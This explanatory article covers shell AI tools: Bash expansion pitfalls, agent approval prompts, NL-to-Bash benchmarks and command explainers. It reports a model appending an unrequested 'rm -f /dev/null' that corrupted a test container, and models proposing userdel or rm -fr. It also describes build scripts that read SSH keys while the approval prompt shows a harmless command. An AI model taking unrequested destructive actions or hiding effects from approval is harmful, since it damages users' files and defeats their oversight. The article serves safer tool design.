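# Language-model tools in the command shell: suggesting, explaining and running commands with user confirmation

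## The shell and the language-model tools that work in it

A command shell is a program that reads a line of typed text, expands it, and starts other programs with the user's rights. The usual example is Bash, the default shell on many Linux systems. With language-model tools for the shell, the user types a request in ordinary language, such as "delete the log files older than a month", and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which produces text in reply to text) supplies a command. Some tools only show the command. Others explain a command the user already has, and the newest run commands themselves, usually after asking the user to confirm.

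The protection that confirmation gives depends on what the user can tell from the command on the screen, which in turn depends on what the shell does with that command after the user presses Enter.

### What happens to a line of text

A simple command starts with the name of a program, followed by options, usually marked with a dash, and then arguments, such as file names. In `ls -l notes`, the program is `ls`, which lists files, `-l` selects the long form of the list, and `notes` is the folder to look in.

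The *Shell Operation* section of GNU's Bash manual lists seven steps in running a command. The shell reads a line, breaks it into words and operators, parses these into commands, performs expansions, sets up redirections, executes the command, and optionally waits for it to finish and collects its exit status.

Expansion is the step that most often surprises people. If a folder holds `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`, the shell changes `rm *.tmp` to `rm a.tmp b.tmp` before running `rm`, because the asterisk is a wildcard that matches both names. The shell also replaces variables with their values, so `$HOME/logs` becomes something like `/home/ana/logs`. If a variable has no value, Bash by default replaces it with nothing and gives no warning, so `$BUILD/tmp` becomes `/tmp`, a different folder. Single quotes prevent both kinds of expansion, while double quotes prevent only wildcard expansion. Either kind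 of quote also keeps a name containing a space together. Without quotes, `rm old notes.txt` tries to delete two files, `old` and `notes.txt`.

Redirection with `>` writes a command's output to a file instead of the screen, and a pipe, `|`, sends it to another program. For example, `find . -name '*.log' | wc -l` counts log files instead of listing them. The shell sets up redirection before it runs a command, so `sort names > names` empties `names` before `sort` can read it.

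When a command ends, it returns an exit status, a number between 0 and 255. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, zero means success and any other number means failure, with 127 used when the shell could not find the command. A pipeline's exit status is normally that of its last command, according to the Bash scripting chapter *Exit and Exit Status*. If the `find` in the counting example fails because its starting folder does not exist, an error message appears, but `wc` still succeeds in counting zero lines, so the pipeline's exit status is zero.

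### One command, word by word

The request about old log files has a standard answer:

```
find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

After the shell processes the command line, it passes seven words to `find`. The first is the program's own name. The second, the dot, is the user's current folder, where `find` starts before searching everything below it. The remaining words form an expression that `find` evaluates for each file from left to right, with an implied "and" between the parts. As soon as one part is false, `find` moves on to the next file. Because the search starts in the current folder, the command's effect depends on where the user runs it. In a project folder it deletes the project's old logs, and in the home folder it deletes the old logs of every program that keeps them there.

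`-name '*.log'` is true of names that end in `.log`. The manual for `find` that GNU (2024) publishes stresses the quotes, which keep the shell from expanding the asterisk first. Leaving them out has three possible results. If the current folder contains no log files, Bash normally passes the pattern on unchanged and the command works. If it contains exactly one, say `server.log`, then `find` receives that name in place of the pattern and leaves every differently named log in the folders below. If it contains two or more, `find` stops with an error. The test also covers more than a reader might expect. It matches hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, and it matches directories, so an empty folder called `old.log` can go along with the files. (Adding `-type f` restricts the command to ordinary files.)

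`-mtime +30` tests how long ago a file's contents last changed. `find` counts this time in 24-hour periods and rounds down, and the plus sign means "more than". A file last changed 30 days and 20 hours ago therefore counts as 30, and the command keeps it. The command deletes only files last changed at least 31 days ago. The extra day hardly matters for log files, but few people would guess it from the command's text.

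`-delete` removes whatever has passed both tests, so it has to come after them. GNU warns that if `-delete` comes first in the expression, `find` will try to delete everything below the starting point, because it carries out the deletion before it reaches any test. So `find . -delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30`, which has the same words in a different order, tries to empty the folder. GNU advises running the command with `-print` in place of `-delete` first, and adding `-depth` to that trial run, because `-delete` turns on `-depth`, which changes the order in which `find` visits files.

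Unlike a wrong answer in a chat window, which the user can ignore, a wrong command takes effect when it runs, with all the rights of the user's account. The operating system checks whether that account may delete a file, but it has no record of whether the user, a colleague or a model composed the command. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), tools that act on the user's machine likewise run commands with the user's privileges, which extend well beyond the current project.

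Files deleted from the shell usually do not go to a recycle bin. The bin belongs to the desktop's file manager, and `rm` and `find -delete` bypass it, so recovering a file depends on a backup or a copy in version control.

`find` normally prints the names of the files it matches, but `-delete` turns that default off. A run that deletes four hundred files and a run that matches none both print nothing and end with exit status zero. A user who meant to be in the logs folder but was in the home folder would see no difference in the output.

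### Who presses Enter

The tools fall into three kinds according to who starts the command.

A tool that only suggests commands leaves the user to run them. An early example is IBM's Project CLAI, a layer of plug-in "skills" around Bash. *Project CLAI* (Agarwal, Barroso and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a session in which the user asks how to compress a directory, the tool answers with a template for the `tar` command, and the user types the real command with real file names. CLAI also had a quicker form, in which it replaced what the user had typed with its own command and let the user choose yes, no or explain. Choosing "yes" ran the replacement. This is already a confirmation in the modern sense, though usually of one short command answering a request the user had just made.

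A tool that explains commands describes a command in ordinary language without running it. People use such tools on commands from web pages and old scripts, or on a suggestion they have just received. Shell-AI, an open-source program, has separate `suggest` and `explain` functions, and its explanations cite the manual pages where possible. After choosing a suggestion, the user can have it explained, run it, copy it or revise it.

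The third kind is the agent, a language model that issues commands, reads their output and decides the next step by itself. The user states a task, and a program around the model, rather than the user, starts each command, often after a yes-or-no question. A person using a suggesting tool reads the result of one command before asking for the next, but an agent's fifth command may depend on the output of the fourth, which the person may never have looked at. It is then hard to judge from the question alone whether to approve the command.

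### One turn of the agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. A language model produces only text, so it can't open a file or start a program. What it can produce is a tool call, a structured instruction such as "run this shell command", and the harness carries the call out. With the log files, one turn goes like this:

1. The user types the request. The harness sends it to the model, along with descriptions of the tools that the model may call.
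2. The model returns a tool call. A cautious first one would be the `find` command with `-print` at the end, which only lists the files.
3. The harness holds the call back and shows an approval prompt, a question by which the user can allow or refuse the action before it happens.
4. If the user allows it, the harness passes the command to a shell, which expands it and runs it with the user's rights. If the user refuses, the command doesn't run, and the harness can tell the model so.
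5. The harness collects the output, shows it to the user and adds it to the text that the model receives next.

The model then returns either another tool call, perhaps the same command with `-delete`, or a final answer. According to Zhong and colleagues, a session can last hundreds of these turns.

The approval prompt appears before the shell expands the command, so the user approves a pattern, a dot or a variable name, and the shell works out afterwards which files these stand for. The command can also be much longer than the request. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a request to replace one word in a file one folder up. Codex asked to run a small script that begins by testing whether the file exists. When a command succeeds silently, the output gives the model as little information as it gives the user. After a successful `-delete`,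 the harness can send back only an empty output and an exit status of zero, and the model has to continue with only that.

Harnesses do not ask the user to confirm every action. Most also give the model built-in tools for reading and editing files, and because the harness implements these tools, it can check the path in each call. In the comparison of six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compiled, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the Copilot agent in VS Code ask by default before a built-in tool writes inside the project folder, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor allow the write without asking. With a shell command, the harness has only a string of text to check before it passes the command to the shell. Users can store rules or choose a setting to skip confirmation for shell commands too.

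### From Tellina to Copilot CLI

Agarwal and colleagues trace assistants in the shell back to the "Internet Softbots" that researchers at the University of Washington built in the early to mid 1990s. The same university later produced Tellina, a neural network that translates English into shell commands. *Program synthesis from natural language using recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes Tellina's output as something for the programmer to review and approve. In its controlled study, programmers with Tellina outperformed those without it even when its commands were partly wrong. The group then released a public collection of examples, described in *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018). They paid freelancers to gather commands from forums, tutorials and course materials and to pair each with an English sentence, and after cleaning they had 9,305 pairs. The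 program `find` appears 6,268 times, largely because the group had begun with a trial collection of `find` commands alone. IBM's CLAI followed in 2020 and included Tellina as one of its skills. It also led to a competition at that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where the winning entry scored 53.2% against Tellina's 13.8%, according to *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023). GitHub later used large language models to suggest and explain commands, through the `suggest` and `explain` commands in its Copilot extension for the terminal.

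The agents came next. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI appeared in 2025, and GitHub's Copilot CLI became generally available on 25 February 2026 (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). That paper, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, described Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI in July 2026 as growing in popularity. Descriptions of these products go out of date quickly. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation gained 41 pages and lost 29 between the book's first edition, which Soldani checked in August 2026, and its second. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that early adopters at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, merged 24% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project) than they would have without Claude Code or Copilot CLI, with a 95% interval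 from 14.5% to 33.7%. However, these engineers had chosen to adopt the tools, and a merged pull request is only a rough measure of useful work.

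## Turning a request into a command

A tool that suggests commands translates a request in ordinary language into an exact command. A colleague who knows the project would understand "delete old logs", but `find` needs a starting folder, a name pattern and a number of days, and the model has to supply whatever the user left out. Most requests are underspecified in this way, so several commands with different effects fit the same words.

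Ambiguous requests make translation hard, because a command can fit the request and still be wrong for the user. Fu and colleagues, whose translation network won the 2020 competition, give the example "merge file A with B in folder C", where folder C may be where B already is or where the merged file should go. Translation is also hard to measure, because a correct command can look nothing like the one an expert had in mind. For example, `grep -w foo bar` and `cat bar | grep -w foo` both find the word "foo" in the file `bar`.

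### From the request to the input line

Before calling the model, a tool usually adds some facts about the machine to the user's words, such as the operating system, the shell and the current folder, because the right command depends on them. On Windows, `find` is a different program that searches for text inside files. On a Mac, `find` searches for files, but Apple's version rounds a file's age up to whole days instead of down, so a command that deletes logs by age removes them a day sooner there than on most Linux systems. A tool can also send a list of the files in the folder to help the model interpret a vague request. If the model runs on a company's servers, though, those file names leave the user's machine.

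The model then writes its answer piece by piece. Running it several times with some randomness gives several candidates. Fu and colleagues' network used beam search, which develops several partial translations at once and returns more than one. A list of candidates is much more useful when they reflect different readings of the request, such as one for the project folder and one for the home folder, than when they are three ways of writing the same command.

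The model returns text, and the tool has to find the command in it. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, told models not to use markdown, which marks code with backticks, but often got markdown anyway. Stray backticks are a problem because Bash runs whatever is between two of them and then tries to run the output as a second command. The usual remedy is to keep only the first block of code in the answer, which yields a clean command but discards any warning below it, such as advice to try `-print` first. Extraction gets harder when the model writes more. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) reports that most models returned or marked the code properly at first, but after a round of reflection they often mixed it with reasoning and examples, so the researchers had to extract it by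 hand.

Finally, the tool delivers the command. It can print the command for the user to copy or retype, place it on the input line for the user to edit and run with Enter, or offer to run it at a single keystroke. The user can accept, reject or edit the suggestion in each case, but editing is easiest on the input line. A command on the input line also runs in the user's own shell, while a tool that runs the command itself normally starts a second shell for it. Running `cd archive` in that second shell leaves the user in the same folder as before.

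### Four answers to "delete old logs"

Suppose Ana works in Bash on Linux, in her project folder `~/shop`. It holds `server.log`, 45 days old, a file called `notes.txt`, and a subfolder `archive` with `march.log`, 200 days old. Other programs keep logs elsewhere in her home folder, and she needs some of them. She types "delete old logs", meaning the project's logs. Here are four commands that a model might return:

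| Command | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | `server.log` and `march.log`, as Ana wants |
| `find . -delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30` | everything in the project folder, including `notes.txt` |
| `find . -name *.log -mtime +30 -delete` | `server.log` only |
| `find ~ -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | both project logs and every other old log in her home folder |

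None of the four contains a syntax error, such as a missing closing quote or a misspelled option. Bash or `find` rejects a command with such an error, usually before the command does anything, so these errors are mostly harmless.

The second and third commands contain errors of effect: they run, but they do something that "delete old logs" could not reasonably mean. The unquoted wildcard is harder to classify because its result depends on which logs are directly in the current folder.

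The fourth command has an error of intent. It does what the request describes, but Ana meant something else. Someone who wanted to free disk space might have typed the same three words and been pleased with the result. The 30 days are also a guess at what Ana wanted, since she never gave an age.

### How researchers decide whether a command is right

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, needs a reference command for each request and a rule for deciding whether the model's command is functionally equivalent to it, meaning that it accomplishes the same task even if it is written differently. Every rule in use is an approximation. Bash is a full programming language, so no procedure can determine equivalence for every pair of commands by reading them, as Westenfelder and colleagues point out.

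The oldest rules compare text. The 2020 competition scored a command by which programs it used, in what order, and how many options it gave them. Fu and colleagues also replaced every file name, path and number with a placeholder, so `/usr/bin` became "a path". This cut the vocabulary their network had to learn from 8,184 items to 776 and slightly raised its accuracy. But the placeholders remove the details that matter to Ana. All four of her commands use one program with the same three options, so a score based on these features would be the same for all four. `rm server.log archive/march.log` has the effect she wants but would score badly because it uses a different program.

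Running the command gives better evidence. *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2024) describes an early test of this kind, built at IBM. The test has 125 cases: 50 single-line Bash commands, 50 longer Bash scripts and 25 tasks in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Each command ran in a container, an isolated Linux environment that the tester can discard afterwards, because models occasionally proposed `userdel`, which deletes a user account, or `rm -fr`. A script then checked the output and the files, and a command failed if it missed an expected file change or made an unexpected one.

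Without examples to imitate, GPT-4o passed 84% of the single-line cases, 68% of the scripts and 64% of the PowerShell tasks. The best of six open models on each suite reached 76%, 32% and 52%. These figures are now dated, but the individual failures are still instructive. Asked to list data files by size, one model produced `ls -lh *.dat | sort -k5`, which looks right but sorts incorrectly because `-h` prints sizes in units such as 1.1K. Another command counted the lines in a set of program files and returned twice the true number, because `wc` prints its own total and the next program in the pipeline added it to the individual counts.

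Testing by execution also fails some correct commands. Vo and colleagues marked one as a failure because it wrote its result to a file instead of the screen, and another because it stored the result in a variable. The test also catches a faulty command only if the files in the test folder make its result wrong. It catches Ana's second command if the folder holds at least one file that should be kept. It catches the unquoted wildcard only if the logs are suitably arranged, and would miss it if they were all in subfolders. To catch the fourth command, the container needs an old log inside the home folder but outside the working folder. Even then, the result depends on the reference command. If its author had the home folder in mind, the test would pass `find ~` and fail the command Ana wants.

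A simpler test is to run the command and check only its exit status. To build training data, Fu and colleagues generated over a million commands, ran them in a virtual machine and kept the roughly 13% that ended with status zero within half a second. They note that `cd .` passes this check although it leaves the user in the same folder, and that a good command can fail because the machine lacks a file it mentions.

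The remaining approach is to ask a language model whether two commands are equivalent. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without written reasoning, scores 131 tasks from the NL2Bash collection this way. The judge compares each answer with a reference command, so flaws in the reference can affect the scores. One task asks for a command that removes the path from each web address and keeps the protocol and host name. The reference is `sed -n 's;\(http://[^/]*\)/.*;\1;p'`, which prints nothing for an address without a path. A command that printed `http://example.com` unchanged would arguably be better, but a strict judge should mark it wrong because its output differs from the reference's.

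### Repairing the test

Westenfelder and colleagues began with InterCode, a benchmark of 224 requests, each paired with a command, and containers to run the commands in. They checked every pair by hand and found 11 duplicates and 102 pairs with at least one error, so slightly more than half of the benchmark was faulty. Some commands didn't do what the request described, and some containers lacked a file or program that the command needed. In 57 pairs, about a quarter of the total, the request described something impossible or gave too little information.

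InterCode had 111 valid pairs. They repaired another 82, dropped 31 and wrote 117 new ones. They report a total of 300 requests, though 111, 82 and 117 add up to 310. They gave each request a second correct command, which brought the test set to 600 pairs. Their reported 441% increase compares those 600 pairs with InterCode's 111 valid ones. Counted by requests, the test set is a little under three times as large. The work took more than 100 hours.

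Benchmark authors complete or remove requests that contain too little information. This was necessary, but it makes the test easier in one respect than real use, where the model receives requests as users typed them. The resulting accuracy figures therefore mostly leave out errors from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

The second problem was deciding whether two commands were equivalent. InterCode ran the reference command and the generated command in identical containers, then compared the resulting files and used word statistics to compare the printed output. Comparing output this way rejects correct commands whose output looks different. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report the disk usage of the current folder, but the first prints a plain number and the second a number with a unit. Westenfelder and colleagues instead gave a language model the request, both commands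 and their output, and asked whether the generated command accomplished the task.

They tested this and eleven other rules on 300 pairs of equivalent commands and 300 pairs of non-equivalent ones, so that guessing would be right half the time:

| How the rule compares two commands | Equivalent pairs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and options (2020 competition) | 20% | 60% |
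| Overlapping word sequences (BLEU) | 39% | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands | 51% | 76% |
| Runs both, compares output by word statistics | 65% | 82% |
| Runs both, GPT-4 compares the output | 91% | 95% |

The abstract's claim to determine equivalence "with 95% confidence" refers to the rule's accuracy on these 600 pairs, and the 16% improvement is the relative gain from 82% to 95%. The wrong pairs were also easy to spot, because Westenfelder and colleagues made them by shifting the column of second commands by ten places, which matched each request with a command for an unrelated task. Telling a file search from a command that prints the date is much simpler than noticing that `-delete` has moved four words to the left. Printed output doesn't help with the third and fourth versions of Ana's command either, since they print nothing and neither does the right version. Only a comparison of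 the files would distinguish them. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule detects near misses, which are the errors a user is most likely to overlook.

Even so, the results in the table are a good reason to run the commands. GPT-4 recognised 51% of the equivalent pairs from the text alone and 91% once it had the output. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model may judge commands better from the text alone.

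Westenfelder and colleagues then tried four ways of improving translation on eleven models. They scored the results with a less resource-intensive rule, which runs both commands and measures how similar the outputs are in meaning. The rule was 90% accurate and missed 17% of equivalent pairs, so the scores may be somewhat too low.

The simplest method was a parser that extracts the command from the surrounding markdown. It produced the abstract's gain of "up to 32%", which means percentage points. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose from 17% to 49%, and Qwen2.5-Coder of the same size rose from 26% to 58%. GPT-4o, the best model in the test, went from 74% to 73%. The small models were already writing many correct commands that were marked wrong because of their formatting.

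Adding 25 example translations before the request helped the small models nearly as much. It also raised GPT-4 from 68% to 73% but had no effect on GPT-4o. Further training on about 41,000 pairs raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 47% but lowered the 8-billion-parameter one from 46% to 40%, probably because the researchers' hardware limited how much of the larger model they could adjust.

The fourth method, constrained decoding, forces the answer to begin with the name of a known program. Westenfelder and colleagues tried it because the first word of the correct command was, on average, about ten thousand times less probable in Llama's output than the words after it. They concluded that choosing the program is the hard part. But the first word may be improbable simply because the model tends to begin its answer with a markdown fence or a polite sentence. The parser's larger gains on the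 small Llama models fit this explanation better. Constrained decoding helped all three Llama models but cut the largest Qwen model's score from 61% to 8%.

During testing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was asked to remove the empty folders from a temporary directory. It wrote a correct `find` command but then added `; rm -f /dev/null`, which nothing in the request suggested. The addition deleted a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output, and this corrupted the test container. On an ordinary Linux machine, the deletion would need administrator rights. Westenfelder and colleagues recommend checking every generated command before running it.

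### What the newest scores measure

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 74% is a poor guide to current models. Research has largely moved from single commands to whole tasks, and the usual test is Terminal-Bench. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic checks and a sample solution. The tasks include compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. An agent can issue as many commands as it likes within the time limit, and only the finished result counts.

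Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%, give or take 3.1 points, running in Claude Code at its highest effort setting. Its full run used 8 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and cost about $4,700. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both running in Codex, reached 58.2%, and Sol's run cost about $600. The leaderboard's newest model came out on 29 September 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

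These scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.64% for the same Opus 5.5 on the older version 2.1, which has easier tasks, and with a different harness, Terminus 2. When version 3.0 appeared in July 2026, the best models solved about 34% of its tasks. Newer models account for most, but not all, of the rise since then. Claude Fable 5 went from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, for which Terminal-Bench's maintainers had removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and given every task an eight-hour limit.

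Such a score does not give an error rate per command. If a task took fifty commands, errors were independent and a single wrong command ruined the task, a success rate of 64.8% would mean that just over 99% of commands were right. But a wrong command does not necessarily ruin a task. An agent can read an error message and try again, so a successful run may contain many wrong commands. A task can also fail without any wrong commands, and the maintainers report that the remaining run errors in version 4.0 are largely refusals and answers that exceed the model's output limit. The automatic checks also do not cover everything that a command might damage on the way, so an agent that deleted an unrelated file in the container could still pass.

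*TerminalWorld* (2026) adds that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine jobs. The instructions also differ, because a Terminal-Bench task has to be specific enough for a program to grade the result. When users report that a task isn't specific enough, the maintainers rewrite it. The model chose a folder based on Ana's three-word request, which no one had rewritten.

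## Explaining a command before it runs

Suppose the answer to Ana's request is `find . -delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30`, the version that tries to empty her project folder. It looks fine unless she knows that `find` evaluates its expression in order. Many tools therefore explain what a command will do before the user runs it. These explanations take at least four forms: a description of each option, a paraphrase of the whole command, a statement of risk and a preview of effects. The forms draw on different information, so they are wrong about different commands.

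### Four explanations of one faulty command

| Kind | Where it comes from | What Ana might see |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss of options | The manual | `-delete`: delete files; `-name`: match the file name against a pattern; `-mtime +30`: last changed more than 30 days ago |
| Paraphrase | A model's reading of the command | "Deletes everything in the current folder" (right) or "Deletes log files older than 30 days" (wrong) |
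| Statement of risk | A judgement by a model or a fixed rule | "High: permanently deletes files" |
| Preview of effects | The files on her machine | A list that includes `notes.txt` |

The website explainshell glosses a command by splitting it into parts and showing the matching manual passage for each. The volunteer-maintained tldr pages instead give a few common examples of each program, each with a one-line description, and the user looks for the closest one. People wrote these texts, and they are mostly accurate about individual options. But Ana's problem is the order of the options, and a one-line gloss of each would be the same whether `-delete` came first or last. The full manual entry for `-delete` warns about order, so a longer gloss could alert her to the problem if she read that far. A gloss can also come from the wrong manual, such as the one for GNU `find` when the user is on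 a Mac.

Because the model reads the whole command, its paraphrase can take account of order, quoting and pipes. It can also get any of these wrong, and a wrong paraphrase is as fluent as a right one. Commands that delete old logs usually end with `-delete`, so a model may well describe that familiar form even when `-delete` comes earlier. A paraphrase can also be too vague to help. "Deletes old logs" is a fair summary of three of the four commands Ana might have received, including the one that searches her whole home folder.

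Risk statements help users pick out a dangerous command among many harmless ones, but are much less useful for choosing between two deletions. The command Ana wants also deletes files permanently, so its risk should be rated "high", the same as that of the command that would destroy her notes.

Only the preview looks at her files, and it would reveal the error immediately if it kept the logic of the real command. GNU advises replacing `-delete` with `-print`. If Ana or her tool simply removes `-delete` instead, the remaining command, `find . -name '*.log' -mtime +30`, prints only the two old logs. This output shows what the command she wanted would delete, not what the command she is about to run will delete.

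### How shai and Claude Code explain commands

shai is a small open-source assistant that writes a command and can then explain it at a keystroke. When the user asks for the explanation, shai sends the model the command but not the request that led to it. Docs.rs' *Shai. Shell AI Assitant*, the tool's documentation, gives the reasons: the request would bias the explanation, and leaving it out helps the user to check the command and to notice hallucinations, meaning things the model has made up. The model briefly describes the command, lists common side effects and usually points out any danger. shai dates from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its output is no guide to what current models can do, but the design doesn't depend on the model.

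Claude Code once had an explainer of its own, built on a different principle. On an approval prompt for a Bash or PowerShell command, the user could press Ctrl+E to see an explanation that a model wrote on demand. According to Anthropic's page on keyboard shortcuts, this existed only before version 2.1.257. That version appeared around the end of August 2026, since Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates*, dates version 2.1.251 to 28 August, and Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) dates version 2.1.259 to 2 September. (The handbook by Soldani, whose second edition dates from November, still lists Ctrl+E as a current feature.)

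An unofficial website hosts what appears to be the feature's source code, in a file named *utils/permissions/permissionExplainer.ts*. Nobody has confirmed that the copy is genuine. If it is, the explaining model received the command, any description that came with it, and up to about 1,000 characters from the agent's last three messages. It had to return four items:

- what the command does, in one or two sentences
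- why "I" am running it, in the first person
- what could go wrong, in under 15 words
- a risk level: low for safe development work, medium for recoverable changes, high for dangerous or irreversible ones

The code left the user's messages out of the explainer's input, but an agent usually restates the task as it works ("I'll remove the old logs now"), so the input would still show what the command was meant to do. The explainer used the same model as the session, but in a separate call made after the agent had chosen the command, so the first-person reason it gave was a reconstruction.

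Today's approval prompt is simpler. In Anthropic's published example, the description "Run the test suite" appears above the command `npm test`, and the user's options appear below it. Anthropic's security page also lists natural-language explanations of complex Bash commands among Claude Code's protections. A user who wants to know more can select "No" and attach a comment such as "explain this first". Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model continues from there. If the user attaches the same comment to "Yes", the model receives it only after the command has run. In either case, the agent that proposed the command answers, with the whole conversation in its context.

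A newer option, "You should know", is off by default and has a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes it as a side agent that periodically rereads the conversation for things the user may have missed, such as a result that may be wrong. The agent runs on the session's model and can't use tools, so it can't open a file to check. It may notice a contradiction in the conversation, but it has no information that the main agent lacks.

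Some users want a command explained when they are asked to approve it. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked for an "Explain" button beside the choices to run or skip a command. In the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, the user proposed that the explanation cover what each option does in that command, the order of the steps in a pipeline, the agent's reason for running the command, and the expected outcome. The user can already ask for this in the chat, but would be more willing to use an agent in the terminal if they didn't have to approve "opaque one-liners".

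### What independence gains and what it costs

shai's reason for withholding the request is sound, because of what people do with an explanation. Ana compares it with what she asked for, and if the two match, she runs the command. The match is evidence only if the explanation could have come out differently. An explainer that knows she wanted old logs deleted can write "deletes old log files" from the request alone, without working through the command at all.

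As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 suggested commands are faulty and that the explainer describes the other 90 correctly. If an explainer that sees only the command exposes 8 of the 10 faults, 92 commands have explanations that match the request, and 2 of those (about 2%) are faulty. If an explainer that relies on the request exposes only 3 faults, 97 commands have matching explanations, and 7 of those (about 7%) are faulty. The user can't see this difference, because a matching explanation is equally reassuring in both cases.

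Withholding the request removes only one source of shared error. If the same model writes and explains the command, the same misconceptions can affect both. A model that interprets `-mtime +30` as "at least 30 days old" will use it that way and explain it that way. The manual is a better check on such errors, and a different model may be. The command itself can also suggest a purpose, through a script name like `clean_old_logs.sh` or a comment that describes the command as read-only. These can bias an explainer much as the request would, and either could be mistaken or deliberately misleading.

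The main drawback is that an explainer that isn't given the user's request can't assess whether the command suits it. For `find ~ -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`, it can correctly explain that the command deletes old logs throughout the home folder, but Ana has to notice that she meant only the project. An explainer given her request and current folder could point this out. The problem is worse with an agent, because a user who asks for an explanation often wants to know why the agent needs the command.

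A tool could avoid much of this problem by calling the model twice. The first call would describe the command without seeing the request, and the second would compare that description with the request and list any differences. The second call might miss something, but the user would still have the unbiased description to read. Two calls take longer than one, which matters if the user is waiting at an approval prompt and has many more to answer.

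### Hard to read, or nothing to read

Zhong and colleagues list approval prompts with too little information among the causes of harm by agents. They classified 31 of the 290 public reports of file misuse they collected, or about 11%, as "uninformative approval". This figure can't be converted to a rate per approval prompt, because nobody knows how many prompts the users in those reports answered without trouble. It probably also misses cases, because a user who never understood what a command did is unlikely to report it.

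Their examples contain two problems. One is a command that is hard to read, like the script that Codex proposed for replacing "hello" with "replaced" in the file `../foo`. The script tells the shell to stop at the first error, exits with a message if the file is missing, runs `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`, and then searches the file for both words, counting the search as a success even if it finds nothing. The whole script is on the screen, but most of it is precaution, and only the `sed` command changes a file.

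A one-sentence paraphrase can help a great deal here: if `../foo` exists, the script replaces every "hello" in it and prints the matching lines. The paraphrase should add that `sed` also replaces those letters inside longer words, so "Othello" would become "Otreplaced". A gloss would be less helpful because it would give the precautions as much space as the edit. It is also easy to preview the change. Without `-i`, `sed` prints its result and leaves the file alone, and a diff (a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a file) then shows that one line changes from "hello" to "replaced". Ana could check that quickly without knowing any `sed`. But if `../foo` is a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere), GNU's `sed -i` replaces the link with an ordinary file, and the diff wouldn't show this because it compares only the contents.

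The other problem is that a command can be easy to read but omit the information the user needs. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in the file `setup.py`. "Runs the project's setup script" is a correct paraphrase, but it would still be correct if the script deleted the user's photographs. `cargo build`, which compiles a project in the language Rust, has the same problem less directly, because packages that the project depends on can include scripts that run during the build. Zhong and colleagues describe how such a script could read the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and alter the shell's configuration while the approval prompt showed an ordinary build command. Anthropic's own example, `npm test`, has the same problem because it runs whatever the project has listed under the name "test".

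Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compare the effects of `make clean && make` in two workspaces. `make` is a program that follows recipes in a project file called the Makefile, and by convention `make clean` removes files produced by an earlier build. In one workspace it deletes only the `build` folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's entire version history. The user's request and the command are the same in both, so an explainer that works from these alone cannot tell the workspaces apart, however capable the model is.

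Soldani suggests five questions to ask before approving a command:

- Which exact files, account or host does it touch?
- Is the target specific, or does it depend on a broad wildcard?
- Can the user reverse it?
- Could it put a credential into the output?
- Could a read-only command get the same information first?

A reader can answer all five questions about Ana's `find` command from its text and a list of her files, but can answer none of them about `python3 setup.py` from its text. A risk label is likely to mislead for `python3 setup.py`, because running a setup script or a build is ordinary development work, which is what the "low" level in the Claude Code file describes.

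An explainer can read the code that the command will run. This works well for a short `setup.py`, and the explanation then draws on the script's contents instead of its name. It is harder when the code is spread across several files or compiled. To test automated approvers, Wu and colleagues hid harmful behaviour in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts and a compiled program. An explainer could read the first two directly, but would have to follow the calls through the third and would find only machine code in the last. With `cargo build`, some of the code may not be on the machine yet, because the build can download missing packages. An agent can also edit a script after the explainer has read it, so the explanation has to describe the version that will run.

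### Dry runs and diffs

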